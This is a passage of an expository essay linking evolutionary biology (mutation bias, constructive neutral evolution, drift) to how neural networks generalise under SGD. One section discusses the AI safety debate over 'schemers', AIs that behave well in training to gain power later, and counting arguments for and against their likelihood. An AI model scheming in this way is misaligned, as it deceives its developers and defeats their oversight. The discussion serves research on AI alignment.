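generations. With N = 1,000, L = 12 and μ = 0.01, there are 120 mutations per generation. A phenotype that one mutation in a thousand produces turns up within about six generations, and one that takes a million mutations needs about 5,800. If all individuals have the same genotype, a larger population barely shortens the wait, because its members keep trying the same mutations.

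To a first approximation, φ is proportional to the size of the phenotype's neutral set, so common phenotypes arrive first. But the approximation can fail badly. Single mutations from one very common structure of 20-letter RNA can produce only about 77% of the other structures, and some of those they can't produce are common overall. A simulated population took about 1,000 generations to find the most frequent of the reachable structures, and more than 42% of the reachable structures had still not appeared after 2 billion generations.

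A less fit phenotype can become fixed if mutation produces it more often. Schaper and Louis started a population on one RNA structure and made two others fitter than it. Mutation produced one of these about 45 times as often as the other. The more frequent one usually became fixed, even when the other was much fitter. They call this "the arrival of the frequent". It differs from survival of the flattest, in which both types are present and compete, because the fitter type may never appear.

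In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) found the same effect in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented to demonstrate the power of selection. A biomorph has nine genes, each a whole number. The range the researchers studied contains 46 million genotypes, which produce about 9.8 million distinguishable figures. Some figures have around 100,000 genotypes each, but about 9 million have only two. When all figures were equally fit, a common one appeared in about seven of 2,000 individuals in each generation, a less common one in a single individual every 28 generations, and a rare one twice in 100,000 generations.

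The researchers then made two figures fitter than the starting one and made all others lethal. Mutation produced the less fit of the two about 50 times as often as the fitter one. Across 1,000 runs for each combination of fitness advantages, the fitter figure seldom appeared before the other had taken over, and raising its fitness could not make it appear sooner.

If mutants arrive at constant rates and each new mutant's chance of spreading is proportional to its advantage, the odds that the fitter phenotype spreads first are its relative supply of mutants multiplied by its relative advantage. With 1/50 the supply and five times the advantage, the odds are 1 to 10. It would need 50 times the advantage for an even chance. This estimate is rough, because mutants don't arrive at constant rates in real neutral sets, where a population that stays on one genotype produces the same few mutants in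 bursts.

The design of both simulations favours the effect, because no single mutation leads from the common phenotype to the fitter one and each run ends as soon as either becomes fixed. They show that how often mutation produces a phenotype can matter more than its fitness, but not how often this happens in nature. The best natural evidence comes from RNA. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 68 broad structural types found in natural RNA molecules 126 letters long. About 10¹² types are possible, yet all 68 are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. They add that selection still determined which molecules survived, since a random sequence with the right structure would rarely do anything useful. Common structures also tend to withstand mutations better, so the match alone can't show whether they prevailed because they arose early or because they were more robust.

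Phenotype bias explains less when the alternatives are equally rare. Most of the figures Dawkins discusses in his book are intricate and have neutral sets of about two genotypes each, so neutral set size cannot explain why one evolved rather than another.

### From genotypes to parameters

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) applies the idea to neural networks, treating the parameters as the genotype and the function as the phenotype. Parameters vary continuously, so one cannot count the settings that give a function f. One can instead draw parameters at random from the distribution used for initialisation and measure how often the untrained network computes f. This probability, called the prior, P(f), is the volume of f's neutral set, with likelier initial settings weighted more heavily.

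The researchers measured P(f) for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. Its 128 input combinations allow 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The same functions came up repeatedly among 100 million random networks, which would almost certainly have computed 100 million different functions if all were equally likely. A function's probability was close to 1/(89 × rank), or about 1.1% for the most common function (rank 1) and one in 89,000 for the thousandth. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, but 100 million samples cannot reveal a probability much below one in 100 million, so the rest of the range is extrapolated from the curve.

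The common functions are simple. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement and found that the most common ones output always 0 or always 1, and that most of the next thousand or so give the same output for nearly all inputs. Louis's group measures complexity by how far a compression program can shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs. This is a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the list, because no general method can calculate that length.

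A version of the monkey at the typewriter explains why simple outputs should be common. A monkey that types at random is very unlikely to produce "01" repeated 500 times, because it has to hit 1,000 correct keys. If it types into a computer that runs whatever it writes, the 21 characters of "print '01' 500 times;" are enough. Outputs with short programs therefore appear far more often. The mathematical version is an upper bound on the probability of a function f, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b), where K is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants for the kind of network. The bound prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple ones to be rare. It shows what form a strong bias would take, but does not prove that a network has any bias.

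This tendency, called simplicity bias, may explain how networks generalise. A learner picking at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit half of the 128 combinations would do no better than chance on the other half. Trained networks often do much better. If they learn functions with probability proportional to P(f) and the true function is simple, they will tend to learn one close to it.

### Neither selection nor drift

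In this account, low training error corresponds to fitness. It explains why the network fits the training examples, but not which of the functions that fit them all it learns. Drift would explain that choice by unbiased random movement among the alternatives. On the volume argument, some alternatives are more available from the start because more parameter settings produce them. Zhang and colleagues explicitly compare this biased supply to the arrival of the frequent.

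Such a bias can arise without gradient noise. Training on the whole data set at every step removes that noise, but the network still starts at a random point and is more likely to reach a large volume of parameter space than a small one. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained this way generalised almost as well as those trained with SGD, differing by a few percent at most. Noise could still determine which of several common functions a run reaches.

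The comparison with biology is weakest in how variation is supplied. Mutation keeps producing new variants at random for as long as a species lasts. In training, the parameters are random only at initialisation, and after that the gradient determines nearly every step. The chance that a network learns a particular function therefore depends on the size of that function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. Zhang and colleagues expect the sizes of basins to be roughly proportional to volumes, because volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude that smaller influences hardly matter. This is plausible but unproven, and it can be wrong even in a very simple case.

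Take a model with one parameter, a threshold t, that answers "yes" to any number above t. The starting value of t is anywhere between 0 and 20, with equal probability. In the two training examples, the answer for 4 is "no" and the answer for 10 is "yes". Any t between 4 and 10 fits both, but these settings give three different functions on the new inputs 6 and 9. Random guessing draws values of t until one fits. Gradient descent moves t in small steps toward the correct range and stops as soon as both answers are right.

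| Answers for 6 and 9 | Values of t | Random guessing | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 4 to 6 | 33% | 30% |
| no, yes | 6 to 9 | 50% | 15% |
| no, no | 9 to 10 | 17% | 55% |

Gradient descent finds the function with the smallest volume most often, because half of all runs start above 10 and every one of those stops just below 10. Experiments are needed to determine whether large networks behave this way or learn each function in proportion to its volume.

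### Does training follow the volumes?

Valle-Pérez and colleagues had assumed that SGD samples the settings with zero training error almost uniformly. Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Louis tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained networks many times on the same examples, recorded how often each function appeared when the training error first reached zero, and compared these frequencies with those predicted from P(f).

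The prediction follows from Bayes' rule, which gives probability zero to every function that makes a training error and preserves the relative probabilities of the others. If only three functions fit the examples, and random settings produce them with probabilities P(f) of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, they should appear in about 90%, 9% and 1% of training runs. Across several standard data sets and kinds of network, the predicted probabilities correlated closely with how often SGD found each function. The researchers concluded that SGD "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias", the preference for some functions over others that fit equally well.

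The agreement is "to first order". On a scale that covers many orders of magnitude, a function that SGD finds five times as often as predicted still lies close to the line. P(f) can therefore explain why a network almost never finds most of the functions that fit, but it is much less informative about why a particular run found one common function rather than another. The comparison also stops when the training error reaches zero, so it does not cover later training, when the loss can keep falling although every label is already correct.

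A correlation also does not show that P(f) is the cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, identify this as the weakness of the earlier work, including their own group's. Nobody had been able to change the bias toward simplicity by much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalise well.

They solved this by using neurons that apply the tanh function, which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. Larger initial weights weaken such a network's bias toward simple functions. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 in networks with ten layers and the same seven yes-or-no inputs. Starting from 1,000 random initialisations, they trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested on the rest. Networks with large initial weights generalised much worse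 than those with small ones when the target function was simple. Both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that they were still more likely as a group. The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If P(f) halves with each bit, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If P(f) falls only by a factor of 1.5, each level has a third more probability than the one below it, and a level 50 bits higher has almost 2 million times as much. The networks with a standard deviation of 1 were close to the case where every level has the same total probability.

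Larger initial weights also change the course of training, so worse generalisation alone would not prove that P(f) was responsible. More persuasive evidence comes from a calculation in which Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. They obtained both numbers without training a network, and the product reproduced the main features of the distribution of complexity that SGD found, for both sizes of initial weights and for several targets. Generalisation also worsened with larger initial weights on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, but those networks are too large for the full calculation.

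### Volume depends on the starting distribution

Unlike the number of RNA sequences that fold into a structure, which is fixed, the volume of a function depends on the distribution used to sample the parameters. The tanh experiments show that the choice of distribution can matter a great deal.

The width of the distribution from which the weights are drawn matters much less in ReLU networks. If the neurons have no added constants, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the output by a positive number, so a yes-or-no answer that depends only on the output's sign stays the same. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution of the same shape therefore leaves P(f) unchanged. Other changes to the distribution, such as making some layers' weights depend on one another, can still change P(f).

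P(f) has an advantage over measures of how steep the loss is around one solution, because rescaling a ReLU network changes the steepness but not P(f). Zhang and colleagues found that P(f) predicted generalisation on image tasks more reliably than steepness did.

P(f) is a property of a function, so it cannot explain why a network learned one mechanism rather than another that computes the same function. For example, the two networks that drew the same skull have the same P(f). One could instead compare the volumes of parameter space that produce each mechanism, but would first have to define which parameter settings count as which mechanism.

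### Guessing instead of training

The most direct test is to find solutions without SGD. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did this by drawing random parameters until a network labelled every training example correctly, a method they call "guess and check". On small image tasks, these networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar loss. Gradient descent is therefore not necessary for generalisation on such tasks.

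The method works only for very small training sets. If each guess has an even chance of labelling an example correctly, 10 examples take about 1,000 guesses, 32 take 4 billion, and 64 take 2 × 10¹⁹. Simplicity bias improves these odds when the correct labels follow a simple pattern, but not nearly enough for the data sets people use in practice.

Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, later found differences between guessing and training even at this small scale. Networks trained with SGD generalised better as they got wider, but random networks with zero training error did not. The benefit of width must therefore come from SGD and not from the volumes. Greater depth made generalisation worse for both, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

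In 2025 Yotam Alexander and colleagues proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, a simplified model theorists use in place of full networks. Guess and check generalises worse as the model becomes wider, while gradient descent can still generalise well. Greater depth helped guess and check in their model, but Peleg and Hein observed the opposite. The effect of depth therefore probably depends on the details. Width is the more serious problem for the volume account, because modern networks are very wide.

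Louis's group has moved some way toward its critics. In the preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) attributed much of the recent progress of large models such as GPT-4 to biases "well beyond just simplicity". In the published version, they say more specifically that these biases probably come from the optimiser. They also say that SGD probably enables feature learning, in which a network develops its own internal representation of the data, and that this helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large data sets. Random sampling of parameters involves no such process.

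The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim. In small classifiers, volume explains most of why training finds some functions and almost never finds others. Nobody has shown that volume explains which of several plausible solutions a large model learns, and the results on width suggest that SGD has a substantial independent influence in large models.

### Counting possible goals

A dispute about AI safety depends on the difference between counting functions and measuring their volume. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether training might produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. According to one counting argument he considered, many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well temporarily, whereas relatively few are the goals its developers intended. On this argument, a schemer is the more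 likely result if all these goals lead to equally good behaviour in training. Carlsmith gave some weight to a loose version of the argument, without assuming that every goal is equally likely.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both. By that reasoning, a network should almost always fail on new data, but in practice it often succeeds.

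In the experiment with seven inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training examples. Nearly all of them do no better than chance on the remaining inputs, yet training tends to produce one of the few that do well when the target is simple. Counting functions would have led to the opposite prediction. The same objection applies to counting goals, unless there is reason to think that each goal takes up a similar volume of parameter settings.

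This does not show that schemers are unlikely. A defender of the argument can stop counting goals and argue that schemers take up a large volume of parameter space, for instance because many different goals lead to the same good behaviour and a simple one among them would be enough. An opponent can reply that scheming needs additional machinery and is therefore complex and rare. Neither side has measured these volumes. The seven-input network was small enough to sample 100 million times and its functions were easy to tell apart, but there is no agreed way to read an AI's goal from its parameters. Even if we had a good estimate of the volumes, we would still need to know how closely training follows them.

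## Constructive neutral evolution and complexity without benefit

Constructive neutral evolution (CNE) offers an explanation for why a feature might grow more elaborate over time without working any better. Parts of an organism come to depend on one another by accident, and selection then prevents their loss. The size of a neutral set doesn't explain this growth, though it can make one outcome more likely than another. Patrick Covello and Michael Gray proposed the idea of CNE in 1993 to account for a strange process in single-celled organisms. *On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution* (Stoltzfus, 1999) generalised the idea and named it.

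### How a spare part becomes indispensable

Gene duplication is the simplest case. Suppose an animal needs a gene's protein in both its liver and its brain, and a copying error duplicates the gene. The second copy is excess capacity, meaning the animal could lose it without harm. Later, a mutation stops the first copy from working in the liver. This would have been fatal before the duplication, but the second copy still works there, so the mutation is neutral and drift can spread it through the species. If another mutation then stops the second copy from working in the brain, the species needs two genes to do what one did before, and selection removes any individual that loses either of them.

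Drift has no preferred direction, so it can't explain by itself why dependencies accumulate. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, point to biased variation. Far more mutations can damage a working gene than can repair a particular piece of damage, so new dependencies arise more often than old ones disappear.

In CNE, a remedy exists by accident before the defect appears, and the defect spreads because it does no harm. Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues (2011), in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity*, call this "presuppression". In the usual adaptationist account, the defect appears first and selection then favours a remedy, but the defect would have to spread through the species while it was still doing harm.

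*Constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 2012) compares the process to the tangling of cords behind a desk. The cords tangle as people move the printer or the router, whether or not they have a good reason to move it, because there are many tangled arrangements and only one untangled one. The paper's biological example comes from ciliates, single-celled organisms that keep some of their genes in pieces. The machinery that cuts out the DNA between the pieces also happens to put the pieces in the right order, so scrambling them does no harm. Six pieces have 720 possible orders, and each piece can face either way. If an arrangement and its exact reversal count as one, there are 23,040 arrangements, and only one is unscrambled.

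### Thirty ways forward and one way back

Covello and Gray wanted to explain RNA editing in trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA. Some of a trypanosome's mitochondrial genes lack many of the letters they need, so the cell inserts the missing letters into the RNA copy. Short molecules called guide RNAs determine where they go. Lukeš and colleagues report that in *Trypanosoma brucei* more than 1,000 guide RNAs direct 2,965 insertions and 318 deletions, with the help of more than 70 proteins. The results are ordinary proteins that other organisms make without editing.

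In the CNE account, the editing enzymes originally had other jobs. A guide RNA arose when the cell happened to copy a fragment of the gene backwards. This guide had nothing to correct at first, because it matched the gene's RNA perfectly. Stoltzfus considers a stretch of the gene with 30 places where it could lose a T, the DNA letter that becomes U in RNA. With the guide present, the cell can restore the missing U, so any of these 30 losses is neutral. After the first loss, the guide is essential. There is then one possible mutation that would restore the lost T and 29 that would each add another site to edit.

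Each step can be reversed, but the gene would almost never go back to working alone by chance. Suppose losing and regaining a letter are equally likely at each of the 30 places. In the long run about 15 places will need editing, and the chance that none will is one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

The guides carry the gene's original sequence, so they must have existed before the gene lost the letters they now restore. This order of events counts against the theory that editing evolved to correct errors that had already spread, but it does not show that each later loss was neutral.

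### Rebuilding an ancient pump

The best experimental case concerns a pump that moves hydrogen ions across membranes inside cells. The pump contains a ring of proteins. Animals and plants build the ring from two kinds, but fungi need three. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, investigated how the third became necessary.

HHMI (2012), the medical research institute that supported one of the team's leaders, describes the method. The researchers compared the sequences of 139 modern ring proteins and inferred what their ancestors looked like 800 million to a billion years ago, just before and just after the change. They then synthesised genes for the ancestral proteins and put them into yeast whose own three ring genes they had deleted. The two proteins from before the change were enough to restore the pump. The yeast needed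 all three proteins from after the change, and each of these could replace only one of the modern proteins.

The third protein came from a duplication. The ancestral protein could occupy almost any position in the ring, but each of its two descendants had lost some of the surfaces it needed to fit beside its neighbours. Together they could fill the ancestor's positions, but neither could alone, and the ring still needed its other original protein. The team then introduced the historical mutations into the ancestral protein one at a time. A single mutation from each descendant's lineage was enough to make all three proteins necessary.

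These mutations seem to arise easily. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications like the one in fungi, in separate lineages. It also gives a newer description of the fungal ring, in which the ring has six copies of one protein and one copy of each of the other two.

The experiment shows that a few mutations that remove functions can produce a more complex machine, but it cannot show how those mutations spread a billion years ago. The three-protein ring has no known new function, but a small advantage in the wild could easily go undetected in laboratory yeast, so Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues say only that the change could plausibly have been neutral. The same method has also produced evidence that added complexity can be useful from the start. Haemoglobin's ancestors first joined in pairs, perhaps neutrally, but the later step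 from two units to four immediately brought useful new properties.

### How common it is, and whether large populations allow it

Few proposed cases have had a test like this. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to CNE, describe most if not all of the examples proposed since 1999 as speculative, and the theory itself as largely verbal. Much of the evidence comes from comparing species. The mitochondrial ribosome, which assembles proteins, has 73 subunits in yeast and 126 in trypanosomes, yet it makes a similar small set of proteins in both. This suggests needless complexity, but nobody has measured how the extra subunits affect a trypanosome's fitness. Meanwhile, some proponents have extended the theory well beyond molecules. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, 2025) applies it to the behaviour of whole animals.

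Simulations give a concrete example of the required bias. Cisneros, Nielly-Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational biases favor complexity increases in protein interaction networks after gene duplication*, modelled proteins that work in pairs. After the gene for such a protein is duplicated, each version can pair with itself or with the other. A mutation appears twice in a pair of identical proteins but only once in a mixed pair, and most mutations weaken binding, so mutations should weaken identical pairs more. They estimated the effects of mutations from 104 real protein structures and gave all pairs the same activity. Mixed pairs became relatively more common for over 60% of the structures. The trend weakened or reversed when mutations could also change how much protein the cell made, or when the pairs differed in activity. In a simulation of gene regulation, *Evolutionary Simulations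 Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination* found that populations reached the same level of complexity with or without selection, but reached it sooner without selection.

A second objection is that complexity takes extra energy, so selection should remove it. The biochemist Dave Speijer made this argument about RNA editing, and also objected that the neutral account relies on drift and makes reversal impossible. Keeling, Leander and Lukeš (2010), in *Reply to Speijer*, answered that any account of editing needs drift for some of its steps, and that a ratchet makes reversal unlikely but not impossible. They added that there is no evidence that organisms with complex cells are so sensitive to extra energy use.

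Slightly harmful steps can accumulate only if the population is small enough, and Kimura's formula gives a rough limit. If each additional edited letter lowers fitness by s, a mutation that adds one is about e^(−4Ns) times as likely to become fixed as a mutation that removes one. With 29 ways forward and one way back, editing tends to spread as long as 29 × e^(−4Ns) is greater than 1, which means 4Ns must be below about 3.4. If s is 0.00001, the limit is an effective population of about 84,000. At 10,000, additions outnumber reversals by 19 to 1. At a million, additions practically never become fixed. CNE with slightly harmful steps therefore suits animals and plants better than bacteria, whose ribosomes are indeed often simpler. If the steps are neutral, population size does not matter.

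Stoltzfus also argues that the tendency does not require neutrality. If mutations that make a system more complex are more common than mutations that simplify it, and both kinds are equally useful for some unrelated reason, selection will fix more of the first kind, and complexity will grow as it would under drift. SGD is not a neutral process, so the argument from bias might apply to neural networks even if the argument from drift does not.

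### When other components take over

Galván's *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning* (2021) applies Kimura's theory to networks designed or trained by evolutionary algorithms. There appears to be no similar literature applying CNE to networks trained by SGD. The comparison below is therefore a new proposal, and its evidence comes from experiments run for other reasons.

The obvious place to look for excess capacity is self-repair, in which a network partly makes up for the loss of a component. Language models contain many attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A few "name mover" heads copy the name Mary to the end. When the researchers disabled them, other heads that had contributed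 little, which they called backup heads, began to do the same job. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found that whole attention layers could compensate for one another, and named this the "Hydra effect".

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct word with how far that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 points but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this measure to Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, using a million tokens (words or parts of words) of its training data. For each head, the researchers averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and removing them still had a small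 but noticeable effect.

Much of this compensation is a by-product of heads performing their usual function, rather than the work of spare components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 Small after the removal of three name movers and found that two "negative" heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. These heads normally lower the score of a word that earlier heads have predicted and that already appears in the text. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads suppress less and the correct name's score partly recovers. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

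Some repair needs no particular component. Models of this kind rescale their internal signal to a standard size before producing an output. Suppose the signal has a strength of 4 toward the correct answer and 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so after rescaling the correct answer gets 4/5, or 0.8. Removing a head that supplied 1 of the 4 shortens the signal to about 4.24, so the correct answer gets 3/4.24, or 0.71. Dividing by the original length of 5 would have given 0.6. Rescaling has made up more than half of the loss, although no other head has changed what it does.

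### Backups are at most the first step

The backup heads are the best candidates for excess capacity, but they may not be spare. A head that does little for sentences about Mary and John may be essential for other text, so researchers would have to remove it and measure the loss on the full range of training data. Even on the same sentences, a second head can be useful when the first already gets the answer right, because greater confidence in the correct answer lowers the loss. If the correct name leads the only alternative by 3 points, the loss on that example is about 0.049. A head that raises the lead to 4 points leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers the loss to 0.018, so it is not neutral with respect to loss.

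A greater difficulty is that self-repair is nearly the reverse of what CNE produces. Just after a gene duplicates, an organism can survive losing either copy, but after CNE it needs both. A network that still performs well without its name movers resembles the organism just after the duplication. To show CNE, researchers would have to find that a component had later lost an ability because a backup also provided it, and that the network now needed the backup. The self-repair experiments examined finished models, so they provide no evidence of this.

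The final condition, that selection preserves the dependency, is easy to meet. Once removing a component would raise the training loss, gradients will usually oppose changes that weaken that component. The doubtful condition is that dependencies are easier to add than to remove.

In biology that asymmetry comes from the number of possible mutations, but SGD computes one direction from the current batch and moves all the parameters together, rather than trying random changes and keeping the harmless ones. So having 29 changes that would deepen a dependency and only one that would undo it does not by itself make SGD more likely to deepen it. Moving all the parameters together also makes some reversals easier. Suppose a model outputs (a + b)·x and the target is 4x. At (a, b) = (4, 0), b can be removed without changing the output, while at (2, 2) removing either parameter causes an error. The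 loss stays at zero along the straight line between these points in either direction, so there is no ratchet.

A ratchet could still form if later layers adapted to the particular way two components divide a task. Undoing the division would then require changes in many places. SGD can make those changes together, but it will not normally cross a region of higher loss, even if a simpler and equally good network lies on the other side.

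### Weight decay and dropout

Most large networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If that fraction is 0.0001, a weight that the gradient does not maintain falls to less than 1% of its original size within 50,000 steps. Gradient noise can also shut neurons down. Spare capacity in a network may therefore disappear before anything depends on it. The same can happen in organisms, where mutations often destroy a duplicate gene before it becomes useful, and a guide RNA with nothing to correct can be lost by chance.

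Weight decay has a less obvious effect on parts that are in use. It acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that a network has two separate paths, that each path multiplies its input by all of its weights in turn, and that the network adds the results. The target is again 4x. One path can do all the work, or each can supply half. The smallest possible sum of squared weights depends on how many weights a path contains:

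| Weights in each path | One path does everything | Two paths share equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

With one weight per path, weight decay favours using both paths equally. Starting from (4, 0), it pulls the first weight slightly below 4. The gradient then raises both weights equally to make up the shortfall, and over many steps the model approaches (2, 2), where both weights are necessary. The result looks like CNE, because two parts now do what one did and the fit to the data is no better. But weight decay steadily pushed the model there, so the change is not neutral if the penalty counts as part of what training minimises. With two weights per path, weight decay favours no particular division, and with three it favours a single path. Real networks have paths that share weights, so this example can't predict what weight decay will do in them, but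 it does show that weight decay can create dependencies as well as remove unused parts.

Dropout is another reason for redundancy, unrelated to CNE. It disables random parts of a network at each training step. In the (a + b)·x model, suppose dropout removes each term half the time and doubles those that remain, so that the average output stays the same. For an input of 1, the average squared error is 16 at (4, 0) and 8 at (2, 2). Splitting the total weight between the two terms lowers the loss that training minimises, so the redundancy has an adaptationist explanation. Dropout can't fully explain redundancy in language models, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in models trained without it. But redundancy may still have had a benefit in those models, because other kinds of noise during training could also favour it.

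### What a test would look like

Finnigan and colleagues had to infer proteins that vanished a billion years ago, but people who train networks can keep the actual ancestors by saving copies during training. A test for CNE would start with a component that researchers can remove from an early copy without raising the loss on the training data, but that a later copy needs. They would remove it from the early copy, prevent it from forming again, and resume training with the same data in the same order. If the network reached the same loss without the component, the later dependence brought no benefit on those data. If the loss stayed higher, the component was useful.

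Because networks can compensate when one head is disabled, the researchers should also disable heads in groups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, has a suitable procedure. It makes four, six or all eight of a layer's heads spread their attention evenly over the preceding text, so that they can't pick out particular words, without altering the other heads.

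Researchers would need to measure the direction of change separately. They could count, across many components and runs, how often a dispensable part becomes necessary without any benefit and how often a necessary part becomes dispensable again. Under CNE, the first change should be more common. Repeating the runs without weight decay or dropout would show whether either caused the difference.

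## Whether gradient noise is genetic drift

Gradient noise looks much like genetic drift. Both come from a finite random sample, average to zero, and shrink as the sample grows. If the two were the same process, Kimura's mathematics might predict how training moves among equally good networks.

Several researchers have derived valid connections between evolution and gradient descent, but none of these connections shows that the random choice of a batch has the same effect as genetic drift.

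### Evolution that works like gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) studied a simple form of neuroevolution, which trains networks by mutation and selection instead of calculating gradients. At each step, the procedure mutates a single network by adding to each parameter a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². If the loss does not rise, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise returns to the old parameters. A larger β makes it accept rises less often.

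Mutations point uphill as often as downhill, but the procedure rejects some of the uphill ones, so the average step points downhill. When mutations are small, the average step is βσ²/2 times the slope of the loss. This is gradient descent with SGD's learning rate η equal to βσ²/2, plus random noise of variance σ² in each parameter. With σ = 0.01, β = 10 and a slope of 1, the average step is 0.0005 downhill, while a typical random step is 0.01. The noise is larger than the downhill trend at first, but the trend grows in proportion to the number of steps and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so after 400 steps each amounts to 0.2.

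Whitelam and colleagues tested a strict version, which never accepts a rise in loss, on a 90-parameter network learning a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to that path except for some of the largest weights.

That derivation comes from the physics of particles. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started from population genetics. In the Gillespie–Orr model, a well-adapted population meets a new environment and improves through a series of beneficial mutations. Selection is strong, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. The researchers imitated this with an algorithm that tries N random changes to a network's parameters and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. They proved that if the changes are small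 and the loss is smooth, then as N approaches infinity, the chosen change approaches the step that SGD would take on the same batch.

They also trained a network of 9,854 parameters this way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied the settings from SGD and tried only 20 changes per step. The network passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the broadest connection. The Price equation is a general formula for how the average of a trait changes when some variants leave more descendants than others. Frank rearranges it into

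Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where Δθ is the change in the average trait, or in a network's parameters. The force f is the slope of fitness or performance, the metric M rescales the movement, the bias b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise that averages zero.

Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and a relative fitness of 0.9, and the other half has a value of 3 and a relative fitness of 1.1. Selection raises the average trait value from 2 to 2.1. In Frank's terms, M is the variance of the trait, which is 1, and f is the slope of fitness against the trait, which is 0.1. A network with one parameter would move by the same amount if its learning rate were 1 and the slope of its performance were 0.1. Frank calls SGD a "quasi-population method" because it averages slopes over a sample of examples, much as selection acts on an average over a population.

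### Where the equivalences stop

Frank's formula includes a noise term, ξ, but doesn't specify the source of the noise. Frank adds ξ to complete the law and describes the result, at that point, as notation for dividing change into parts. Two processes can fit the formula even if their noise has different causes and acts on different things.

In the theorem by Kucharavy and colleagues, SGD and the evolutionary algorithm use the same batch, so the theorem shows that both respond to batch noise in the same way. The only other randomness comes from trying a limited number of changes, and it disappears as N goes to infinity, just as drift disappears in an infinite population. The model also assumes strong selection, with N times the selective advantage far above 1, so it excludes neutral and nearly neutral mutations, whose fate depends mainly on drift.

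N is also not quite a population size in Kimura's sense. The N candidates are all new mutants of one parent, and the algorithm keeps only one of them for the next step, so there are no variant frequencies for drift to change. When N is small, chance determines which mutations are available, and selection then picks the best. This is closer to chance in the supply of mutations than to neutral drift, although Kucharavy and colleagues connect it with drift and suggest that it resembles added noise in SGD.

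The MNIST experiment is also far from the theorem's limit. In a space of 9,854 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. The best-aligned of 20 random directions would typically be about 89 degrees away from it. SGD's steps are noisy too, but less so. When the researchers froze a network and compared the steps from different batches of four images, the most common angle was 80 degrees. If the errors in two such steps are independent, each step is about 65 degrees from the one the whole training set would give. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that random search succeeds anyway because a large network has many directions that lower the loss. They may well be right, but in that case the experiment shows that a greedy random search can train a network, and gives little evidence about whether it takes the same route as SGD.

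Whitelam and colleagues calculate the loss on all the data at every step, so the noise in their work comes from mutation rather than from batches. This noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas SGD's noise depends on how the examples differ.

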